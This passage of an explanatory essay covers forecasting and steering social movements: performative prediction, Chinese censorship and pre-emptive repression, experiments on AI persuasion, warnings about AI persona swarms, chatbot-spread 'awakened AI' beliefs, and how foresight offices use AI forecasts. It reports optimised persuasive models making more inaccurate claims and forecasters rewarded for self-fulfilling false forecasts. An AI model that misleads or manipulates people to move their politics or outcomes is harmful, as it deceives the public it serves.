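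A forecaster can get around this by choosing between forecasts at random. In the last example, she could announce 29.9% a third of the time and 30% otherwise. Turnout would be 70% after the first forecast and 10% after the second, for an average of 30%. Her forecasts would match the average almost exactly, although turnout at any single march would never be close to 30%.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that forecasters can always find forecasts that are calibrated in this sense, even when a small change in the forecast causes a sudden change in how people react. It also shows that such forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes. Calibration is therefore weaker evidence of skill when the public hears the forecasts. The method also needs many observations, because the error shrinks only with the square root of their number.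 There are enough school dropouts and loan defaults to use it, but too few revolutions.

### Which way people react

*Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) tested how people respond to news about other people's plans. A week before Hong Kong's annual pro-democracy march in July 2016, the researchers asked university students whether they planned to go and how many of the other students in the study they thought would. About 17% planned to go. The day before the march, the researchers gave this figure to a random two-thirds of the 1,234 students in the final sample.

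Students who had underestimated others' turnout became 2.1 percentage points less likely to march, and those who had overestimated it became 6.4 points more likely. On average, the forecast moved students' own turnout 2.7 points in the opposite direction to their beliefs about others' turnout, so it partly undermined itself. Students reported their own attendance, and the drop among those who had guessed too low was only marginally significant, but the results for both groups support the same conclusion.

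This conflicts with Granovetter's and Kuran's models, in which a bigger expected crowd always attracts people. Cantoni and colleagues suggest several reasons why it might discourage students instead. If enough others will march anyway, a student can stay at home and still benefit. The students also thought a larger march was more likely to provoke a crackdown, and marching in a small crowd is a better way to show conviction. The researchers expect such reactions mainly in long-running movements under partly free governments. In a single uprising that will either topple a dictator or end in defeat, they think people may be more likely to join when they expect a large crowd.

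Supporters of opposing movements can even react differently to the same kind of forecast. For rallies in Berlin in 2018 and Erfurt in 2019, an expert forecast of high turnout on their own side made left-wing supporters more willing to attend and right-wing supporters less willing, each by about a sixth of a standard deviation. Forecasts of the opposing side's turnout had no detectable effect. Voters can likewise move towards the party that leads in the polls or the one that trails, and researchers disagree about how strong each effect is, according to Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*.

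Someone who wants to enlarge a movement by predicting its success would therefore need to know whether expecting success makes people more likely to turn out or more likely to stay home.

### A good score for the wrong reason

Machine-learning researchers use the term "performative prediction" for a forecast that changes what it predicts. If a video site predicts that someone will like a clip and shows it prominently, the person is more likely to watch it. If a navigation app predicts a clear road, drivers fill it. A forecast that nobody sees or acts on changes nothing, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, goes too far in claiming that the effect occurs whenever a prediction concerns people.

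Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a forecaster can now reduce errors by learning more about the world as it is, or by steering people towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

Ordinary scoring can reward the second. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models a self-fulfilling forecast as

q = αf + (1 − α)p

where p is the chance of an event if no forecast affects it, f is the published forecast, q is the chance after publication, and α is the strength of the forecast's influence. Suppose an uprising has a 30% chance and α is 0.5. An honest forecast of 30% leaves the chance at 30%, and the forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.21. If she announces 0% instead, the chance falls to 15% and her expected score improves to 0.15. Her forecast is false, it has made the uprising less likely, and the scoring rule rewards her for it.

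The same paper models the opposite reaction, in which supporters of a near-certain winner don't bother to vote. In that model, announcing a true 90% chance of victory cuts that chance to about 64%. To be right, a forecaster would have to announce about 78%.

A forecaster's power to steer a movement depends on how many people rely on her. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define "performative power" as the average change in people's behaviour or data that a firm could cause by changing its algorithm. In a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most performative power, and tailoring predictions to individuals increases a firm's power. Two firms with interchangeable services have none, because users can switch freely between them. If most of a country asked one AI assistant whether tomorrow's protest would be large, that assistant would have far more influence than one of fifty forecasting websites.

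### Suppression

Governments have long wanted to combine forecasting with control. In 1964 the US Army began planning Project Camelot, a study of the causes of revolution, through a research office at American University. The Army expected to spend up to $6 million, and the project's planners hoped for a model that could "predict and influence politically significant aspects of social change" in developing countries.

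In 1965 a consultant for Project Camelot approached academics in Chile without telling them that the US Army was paying for it. The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung, who had refused to take part, helped to expose the project. Chilean politicians and newspapers were furious, and the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, cancelled it that July. Camelot never produced a model, so although it shows what the Army wanted, it is little evidence of what was possible.

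*Focal Points, Dissident Calendars, and Preemptive Repression* argues that governments can anticipate the dates around which dissidents might gather, such as anniversaries, and detain people beforehand. In China from 1998 to 2014, such dates alone seem to have accounted for more than 20% of dissident detentions. These detentions tended to be shorter and less formal than others, which suggests that the police mostly wanted to keep people out of the way for a few days.

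*Defending Stability under Threat*, which covers more than 3,100 protests in three Chinese megacities, found fewer protests than usual before and during nationally important dates. That fits with pre-emptive repression, although organisers may also choose to wait. The police don't always succeed. China has nearly 30% more protests on the anniversaries of failed pro-democracy movements than on other days.

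Censorship in China also relies on a rough forecast of which topics could lead people to protest. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) downloaded millions of posts from nearly 1,400 social media services before censors could remove them, then checked which were later taken down. The censors left up much harsh criticism but removed posts about events that could lead to collective action, including posts that supported the government. For example, after the artist Ai Weiwei was arrested in April 2011, posts about him surged and so did censorship, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media*.

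Deleting everything would also deprive the government of information. In *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?* (2017), Qin, Strömberg and Wu examined 13.2 billion posts from 2009 to 2013 and found millions that discussed protests and helped to predict real events. But in *Social Media and Collective Action in China* (2024), the same researchers found that social media substantially helped protests and strikes spread to other cities, and from one cause to another, despite the censorship.

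The best evidence on AI comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which compared local unrest in China with police purchases of facial recognition. Police bought more of it after unrest, which would distort a simple comparison between places with more and less of it. The paper therefore looked at how much unrest rose when weather conditions made it more likely. Where police had built up one standard deviation more facial recognition, the weather's effect on unrest was about a quarter smaller. Where they had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the effect was smaller by half or more.

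Facial recognition bought by other government agencies had no significant effect, which makes it less likely that these places were just better governed. But the estimates are imprecise. In the basic version, the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. The researchers measured unrest with a database built from news reports, which censorship could distort, but they got similar results for more and less politically sensitive types of unrest.

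The study is better evidence about control than about forecasting. Police purchases rose only slightly before unrest and much more in the quarter after it, so the police were mostly reacting. Police can also use facial recognition to identify people who have turned up at a protest or whom they already suspect, without predicting which movement will grow.

Governments can also reduce the backlash. Pan, Xu and Xu found in a survey experiment that charging a dissident with a non-political crime lowered people's opinion of the dissident and made them less willing to protest on the dissident's behalf.

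Even so, China's government failed to prevent the protests against its zero-COVID policy in 2022. Freedom House counted 216 of them. They became more frequent over several months and peaked in late November. A week later, the government effectively abandoned the policy. It then punished some of those involved. More than 100 people are known to have been arrested, according to Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *China's 'White Paper' Protests* (2025), named after the blank sheets that protesters held up. CIVICUS Monitor's *Xi regime targets activists, journalists, ethnic minorities, foreign critics and underground churches* (2026) reports that protests still occur in China but that the authorities quickly repress them.

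### Persuasion

A government or party could also try to change what people want. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in Britain each talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to change their minds about one of 707 political issues. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model.

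Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, made much less difference. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. When everything was optimised for persuasion, they moved people about 16 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, and moved those who initially disagreed about 26 points.

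The most persuasive models were also less accurate. About 30% of their claims were inaccurate in the fully optimised condition, compared with 16% without that optimisation. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, most of the original effect had gone, though the 36% to 42% that remained is a lot for a single conversation.

Choices between candidates can be harder to shift. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Two months before the 2024 US election, a model that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. One that argued for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposition voters were around 10 points.

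Again, much of the models' persuasive effect came from factual claims, and they became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. Models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

Both studies paid people to talk with an advocate for one side. Outside an experiment, the people a campaign most wants to convert can end the conversation, and the other side can deploy its own model. The experiments measured attitudes and voting intentions, but joining a movement takes more than a change in either.

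Among the Hong Kong students, about 17% planned to march, but only 3% later said they had. If an AI system had raised the share planning to march by ten points, and the new recruits had followed through at the same rate, fewer than two extra students in a hundred would have marched. The actual increase would probably be smaller, because students recently persuaded by a chatbot are likely to be less committed than those who had been angry for years.

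### Manufactured support

Someone who can't persuade people directly can try to make a cause look more popular than it is. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in Science, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn that one operator could run thousands of AI personas that remember past conversations, join real communities and adapt to the responses they get. People who saw many seemingly unrelated accounts agree might mistake that agreement for a consensus. The paper also warns that such operations could fill the web with text used to train later AI systems.

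The mechanism is plausible, because a complex contagion needs several independent sources and a swarm can imitate them. By adding 334 fake members to a 1,000-member forum, an operator could make up a quarter of it, the share that was enough to change the group's chosen name in Centola's naming game. But a creed is harder to change than a name, and the Science paper argues about what could happen without measuring whether a swarm has ever built a movement.

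Older operations had mixed results. In May 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency used two Facebook pages to call opposing rallies outside an Islamic centre in Houston. Senator Richard Burr said the advertising cost about $200. People came to both rallies, but only a few dozen in total, and no movement followed.

Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023, *Nature Communications*) studied exposure to the agency's Twitter accounts during the same year's presidential campaign. They found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and that these were mostly people who already identified strongly as Republicans. Exposure had no meaningful relationship with changes in attitudes or voting. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert operations that used its models, and that none seemed to have gained much of an audience from using them. That result is weak reassurance, because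 current models are far more capable and the most successful operations may be the ones nobody has found.

Fake posts may be better at distracting people than at recruiting them, because changing the subject doesn't require convincing anyone. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument* (2017), King, Pan and Roberts estimated that people working for the government wrote about 448 million posts a year. These mostly praised the country or changed the subject, often in bursts when protest seemed possible.

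Chatbots have also helped create shared beliefs that nobody seems to have planned. In 2025 some users became convinced that a chatbot, most often GPT-4o, had awakened as a conscious being with a spiritual message. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes how these users gathered on Reddit and Discord, adopted common symbols such as the spiral, and shared texts meant to bring out the same personality in other chatbots. Nobody knows how many believers there were, because chatbots wrote many of the posts.

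When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o that August, enough users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Their attachment to the model had produced a small campaign that OpenAI evidently hadn't expected. A company can apparently influence what thousands of people believe without being able to forecast or control the result.

### Why stopping is easier than starting

A good forecast doesn't by itself tell anyone how to change the outcome. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead but can't change them. To steer a movement, a manipulator needs to know what would happen after each possible action, and ordinary forecasts don't provide that. A model can correctly rank a country as at high risk of an uprising because its infant mortality is high, but lowering infant mortality might not prevent one.

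Chance also limits manipulators. Suppose a movement would win in 30% of reruns of history, and a secret campaign raises that to 35%. The campaign changes the outcome in only one rerun in twenty. The manipulator would also struggle to learn what works, because reliably detecting a five-point difference would take about 1,400 movements with the campaign and 1,400 without it.

The experiments of van de Rijt and Macy suggest that fake early supporters could more easily decide a movement's position on a new and obscure issue than make people adopt a cause they dislike.

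A government may need much less information to stop a movement than to steer it. An essay in Endnotes, written for the tenth anniversary of the 2011 Arab uprisings, makes an extreme version of this claim: "If revolutions could be predicted, they would never happen." It argues that any science that could predict them would immediately become a tool of government.

That is too strong, because a government can ignore a correct warning, or respond so brutally that more people join. But the essay's point partly holds even when forecasts are poor. Suppose 100 people in a city of a million would organise an uprising, and a risk score picks out 80 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The police would have a list of about 10,080 people, fewer than 1% of them organisers. The list would be almost useless to a court that required evidence against each person, but police who were free to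 detain or threaten everyone on it for a weekend could remove most of the organisers.

False alarms limit a forecaster who has to be fair much more than a government that can let innocent people suffer for its mistakes. Arrests may still fail, because real crowds are harder to stop than those in Granovetter's model, and repression can win a movement more supporters, as it seems to have done in Bangladesh.

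A government that acts on every warning also can't easily tell whether its forecasts are accurate. If it arrests people and nothing happens, the arrests may have prevented an uprising or the warning may have been false. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe conditions under which data can distinguish the two, such as some randomness in the predictions. A security service is unlikely to ignore a random half of its warnings, so it may keep repressing people based on a useless score that it believes works.

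### Safeguards and their costs

One proposal is to keep detailed forecasts of unrest secret so that police can't use them against protesters. But governments can make their own forecasts, and secrecy would deprive aid agencies, journalists and protesters of the same warning. Publishing only each country's yearly risk of unrest is a reasonable compromise, because it helps with emergency planning without identifying organisers or towns, though governments could still make more detailed forecasts in private.

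Competition would reduce any one forecaster's power to choose among self-fulfilling outcomes. A public forecast of 70% turnout would have less effect if four rival forecasters announced 10%. But the economic result that two firms are enough for competition assumes that people can switch freely, and many AI forecasters run on the same few models. If those models share a bias, five forecasters may steer people in the same direction as one would, without anyone intending it.

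Forecasters could also give two estimates, one assuming nobody hears the forecast and one assuming it is public. Comparing them would show any influence the forecast has, but only one of the two situations ever happens, so nobody could score the other estimate.

The law can restrict some uses. Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for national security, and forecasts about a place generally fall outside the ban. Nor does the Act bind the governments most likely to arrest people before a protest. Export controls on surveillance technology would have little effect on China, which makes its own. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese firms became about three times as likely to start exporting after they won a police contract in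 an area with recent unrest.

AI companies could refuse to train models to persuade and test how accurate the models' political claims are. The accuracy tests would help, since the most persuasive models in the British experiments also made the most errors. A model could still mislead people with true but one-sided facts. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that special training made a small open model about as persuasive as GPT-4o, so restrictions on the largest companies wouldn't stop a determined campaign.

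Schroeder and colleagues recommend that platforms look continuously for coordinated accounts, that users have ways to prove they are human, and that an independent observatory collect evidence on influence operations. Such proof would make swarms more expensive to run, but any system that links accounts to identities could also expose dissidents. Some systems are designed to confirm that someone is a person without revealing who, but protesters who relied on one could be jailed if it failed to keep them anonymous.

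Detecting fake campaigns has the same base-rate problem as forecasting. Real movements also have shared slogans, sudden bursts of posts and many new accounts, so a detector can mistake them for fakes. Suppose one in fifty fast-growing online campaigns is fake, and a detector catches 80% of the fakes while wrongly flagging 5% of the real ones. Only about a quarter of the flagged campaigns would be fake, so a platform that automatically removed them all would suppress about three real campaigns for every fake one.

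## What can strategic foresight use?

Most government offices that look ahead do so to help ministries plan, not to decide whom to arrest. For instance, they ask what would happen to an aid programme or a military base if the host government fell. This work is called strategic foresight. *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), a World Economic Forum paper written with the OECD, defines it as "the disciplined exploration of possible futures to inform present-day decision-making".

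### Scenarios and odds

Foresight offices scan for early signs of change, such as a preacher whose sermons are spreading among soldiers. Some also warn officials about dangers that require a decision. To stress-test plans, the offices write scenarios, contrasting stories about how the future might go. In July 2026, for example, the UK's Government Office for Science published five scenarios about the future of AI for departments to test their policies against (Aldane, 2026, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*).

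A scenario can be useful without a probability. Suppose an embassy's evacuation plan depends on one airport road. A scenario in which a religious movement blocks that road exposes the weakness, whether the chance of a blockade is 2% or 30%. But the embassy can't tell from the scenario how much to spend on a second route. Vivid scenarios can also distort judgement. Tetlock found that working through scenarios could lead experts to give the possible outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100%.

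Thomas Scherer reviewed more than 100 books and articles for his fp21 report on prediction in foreign policy. He found good evidence that trained forecasters and statistical models work, but little evidence on whether foresight does, because its practitioners have shown little interest in testing it.

### What *Global Trends* saw coming

The best-known long-range foresight reports were the *Global Trends* series, which the US National Intelligence Council published about every four years from 1997 to 2021. The council described them as a framework for policymakers rather than specific predictions, so their accuracy is hard to judge.

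Their most striking success with a movement was one of the four fictional scenarios in the 2004 edition, a letter supposedly written in 2020 by a grandson of Osama bin Laden about the rise of a new caliphate. Islamic State proclaimed a caliphate in June 2014, but few Muslims accepted its caliph's authority, whereas the caliph in the scenario had wide appeal among them. The council gave the scenario no probability, so we can't tell whether it considered a caliphate a serious possibility or included the scenario only to provoke thought.

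The 2008 edition identified a band of countries with very young populations, including much of the Middle East, as prone to instability, but it didn't forecast the wave of uprisings that began in Tunisia two years later. The 2017 edition predicted that populism would grow on the left and right, but by then Britain had voted to leave the European Union and Donald Trump had won the presidency.

The last edition of the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends* (2021) gave the council's own view, not the agreed position of the intelligence agencies. It forecast more political volatility as governments fell further short of what people demanded. The later uprisings in Sri Lanka, Bangladesh and Nepal fit that forecast well, but so would uprisings in almost any other period.

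There may be no further editions. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, abolished the group that wrote the series. According to the *Fact Sheet* from her office, ODNI, her team found that a draft of the 2025 edition broke professional standards and promoted a political agenda contrary to the president's priorities. The fact sheet gives no examples. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* reports that former officials told The New York Times the material on climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's message on fossil fuels.

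Gabbard also told IARPA, which had funded both Tetlock's tournament and EMBERS, to work on near-term problems instead of long-term concepts.

### Can anyone score a twenty-year forecast?

Luke Muehlhauser wanted to know how far the large grantmaking organisation he worked for could rely on forecasts of ten years or more. For *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he looked for past forecasts to check and commissioned a new study of them, but concluded that it was difficult to learn much from the record.

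Many of the forecasts were too vague to check. A 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 could be right or wrong depending on what counts as reliable. A 1980 forecast of a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000 is easier to check, because it can be compared with the actual figure of about 6.1 billion. But some precise forecasts were also hard to check. One was for 400 cities of more than a million people by 2000, but the available sources didn't give figures for exactly that year.

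Forecasters rarely stated probabilities, so nobody could check their calibration. Their forecasts usually couldn't be compared with those of a simple method either. Muehlhauser also warns against comparing forecasters across subjects, since weather forecasters have far more data than forecasters of new social movements.

Tetlock's early research avoided most of these problems, and some of its questions looked 25 years ahead. When he published the results in 2005, few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. Muehlhauser noted that accuracy had fallen less at a five-year range than people often assume. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published results for forecasts of up to 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The nuclear result shows that some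 long-range political forecasting is possible, but border changes often depend on separatist movements, so the border result isn't encouraging for long-range forecasts of movements.

### When a 4% warning is worth acting on

An office can use a forecast that is probably wrong if preparing is cheap enough. Let p be the probability of the event, C the cost of preparing and L the loss that preparing would prevent if the event happened. Preparing is worthwhile on average when

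p > C / L

In the example of 160 countries, a warning meant a 4% chance of an uprising. If an uprising would cause a preventable loss of 50 and preparing costs 1, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%, so the office should prepare. It would spend 1 to save an average of 0.04 × 50 = 2. If preparing costs 10, the threshold is 20%, and the office should not prepare, because it would spend 10 to save the same average of 2.

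L is only the part of the loss that the preparation would prevent. If emergency stocks would prevent half of the loss of 50, the threshold for the cheaper preparation rises to 4%, and the office would just break even if it acted on the warning.

The rule also shows how a model can be valuable even when most of its alarms are false. In the example, the model flags about 33 countries, which account for 1.28 of the 1.6 uprisings expected each year. The table shows the result if each country prepared costs 1 unit.

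| Where the office prepares | Cost | Average loss prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flagged countries | 33 | 64 | 31 |
| All 160 countries | 160 | 80 | −80 |

The office gains 31 a year by using the model, even though 96% of its preparations turn out to be unnecessary. Without the model, its best choice would be to do nothing.

This works only if the probabilities are about right. If the true risk in flagged countries is 1.5% instead of 4%, the office loses money on average, no matter how well the model ranks those countries.

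### What AI adds

A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Alexander. At about $1.40 a question, an office can have AI forecast thousands of possible events. It can also update the forecasts regularly and have someone review any forecast that crosses the threshold for making a particular preparation.

AI could also help turn scenarios into forecasting questions. For the caliphate letter, a good one would have been "Will an armed group that controls a major city proclaim a caliphate by 2020?" The answer was yes, and a probability from 2004 would have shown how seriously the council took the idea. A language model could draft hundreds of such questions from a set of scenarios, but it is less clear how good they would be. In late 2025, the superforecaster Ryan Adler, who writes forecasting questions for a living, found that leading models wrote them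 poorly (Adler (2025), *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can't Ask the Right Questions*), though the models have improved a lot since then.

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested a way to find the most useful questions, those whose answers would most change the forecast of a larger outcome. Experts draw a "conditional tree", a branching diagram of events that would make that outcome more or less likely.

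Trees like these rely on conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a government cuts fuel subsidies. An uprising has a 24% chance if it does and a 4% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance is 0.3 × 24% + 0.7 × 4% = 10%. *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a guide from the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, explains that an ordinary forecast combines the conditional forecasts and is less informative than they are. In this example, the preparation that costs 10 isn't worthwhile at 10%, but becomes worthwhile once the government announces the cut.

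### Would the policy cause the uprising?

A government considering a crackdown needs a causal forecast, meaning an estimate of what the crackdown itself would change. A conditional forecast can give a very different answer. Suppose half of all years are tense, with a 20% chance of an uprising, and half are calm, with a 2% chance. The government cracks down in 80% of tense years and 10% of calm ones, and the crackdowns have no effect. Uprisings will still occur in 18% of years with a crackdown and only about 5% of years without one, because crackdowns mostly happen when the country is already tense.

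Alexander suggests that AI could get closer to a causal forecast by making a separate forecast for every combination of relevant conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, which would cost about $1,400 at the price above. An office could then compare cases that differ only in whether there was a crackdown. The comparison would be misleading if it left out something important, such as what the secret police knew. Alexander also says no studies show how well the method works.

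Around November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and seemed not to fully understand what a condition was. Alexander reported in November 2026 that experts there thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions, but wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person.

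The institute has also built a test using Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete over centuries. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on, which nobody can do with a real country. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) reports the first version, in which the researchers switched a civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold. Each of the nine models made better forecasts on average when told about the change, but the researchers described this as a demonstration and not a full test.

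The November version, reported in *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), is much larger. The researchers paused eight Freeciv games at turn 60 and replayed each 1,000 times to find out how often different events happened. They asked 24 language models for a forecast, revealed one true fact about what happened later in the game, and asked again. If that fact held in 400 replays and the event happened in 100 of those, the right answer would be 25%.

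When the fact made a real difference, the models changed their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they got the size of the change wrong so often that, on average, they would have done about as well by ignoring the fact. Their typical error was about 34 percentage points. Ignoring the new fact and using the event's base rate in other games gave a typical error of about 25 points, and no model did better.

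The models did better on a causal question about a simulated epidemic. Lee and colleagues asked how many people would be infected if 25%, 50% or 90% of the population received a vaccine. All 23 models that answered every question beat a simple forecast that ignored the vaccine. This is weaker evidence about politics, because an effective vaccine predictably reduces infections, while even the direction of a crackdown's effect is uncertain. In Bangladesh, that direction seems to have changed within days.

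Lee and colleagues ran the models on their lowest available reasoning settings, so a full AI forecaster would probably do better. Still, an office shouldn't assume a system that matches superforecasters on ordinary questions is equally good at predicting a policy's effects.

### How foresight offices use AI now

In mid-2025 the OECD and the World Economic Forum surveyed 167 foresight experts in 55 countries. Two-thirds used AI in their work. Of those, 69% used it to analyse trends, 63% to develop scenarios and 60% to scan for early signs. Fewer used it to make forecasts. Forecasting was most common in civil society organisations, where a third of AI users did it.

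The most common benefit was saving time, and the most common worry was that AI's output was unreliable, shallow or unoriginal. Some experts thought AI was particularly bad at identifying unlikely disruptions, because it learns from what people already know. 53% of government staff said they had the skills to use AI in foresight, compared with 93% of those in business. Only 27% of users said their organisation had formal ethical guidelines for it.

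The survey shows what members of foresight networks thought of AI in mid-2025. It didn't test whether AI made their work more accurate, and much of the criticism may be out of date. But so few used AI for forecasting, which suggests that many offices hadn't tried the use best supported by evidence.

### Shared mistakes and ignored warnings

In the survey, 51% of respondents used off-the-shelf tools, most often Copilot and ChatGPT, which at the time relied largely on the same company's models. If five governments ask similar systems about the same country and all get an estimate of 3%, they may wrongly treat the answers as five independent estimates.

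Using models from different companies may not help much. Lee and colleagues had 28 models forecast real measles outbreaks in American states. Each model gave a number that cases should exceed at most a quarter of the time. At 20 weeks, cases exceeded that number 82% of the time on average, and all 28 models set it too low. An office can protect itself by writing down its own estimate before looking at the AI's, then combining the two. The fp21 report describes two studies in which the average of a statistical prediction and an expert's adjusted version of it was more accurate than either.

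An exact forecast can also be badly wrong. Lee and colleagues had models forecast 940 rare events in a simulated city. The events' true probability averaged 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. Some of this overestimation was unavoidable, because the researchers chose events they knew to be rare, information the models didn't have. But an office that trusted a forecast of 30% would spend more than ten times what the preparation was worth.

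People can misread correct numbers too. *Using Quantitative and Qualitative Models to Forecast Instability* (Goldstone 2008) includes a chart in which about 90% of the countries in the highest-risk tenth had a crisis within two years. But the chart's sample has roughly one crisis for every three stable cases, while the real rate is about one in fifty. In the later test on 1995 to 2004, the risk in the highest-risk tenth was about 11%. If the threshold for the expensive preparation were 20%, an official who took the chart literally would make it even though the risk found in the test was below the threshold.

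Officials may also ignore a warning that deserves action. US intelligence analysts must describe a probability of 1% to 5% with the standard term "almost no chance" or "remote". A 4% risk of an uprising is high enough to justify the cheap preparation in the example, but few ministers would spend money preparing for something described as having "almost no chance".

Even a minister who acts on warnings may soon stop, because many in a row can fail to come true. If 25 independent warnings each have a 4% chance of coming true, there is a 36% chance that none will. Experience doesn't necessarily help, either. In an experiment that Scherer describes, people with national security experience were more likely than others to ignore an algorithm's advice, and their forecasts were less accurate.

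One remedy is to agree on the response before there is a warning. An embassy could decide to update its contact lists when a forecast reaches 2%, book aircraft at 20% and send families home at 40%. Officials would then argue about the costs while nothing was happening, and a forecast of 4% would lead to a specific, inexpensive action.
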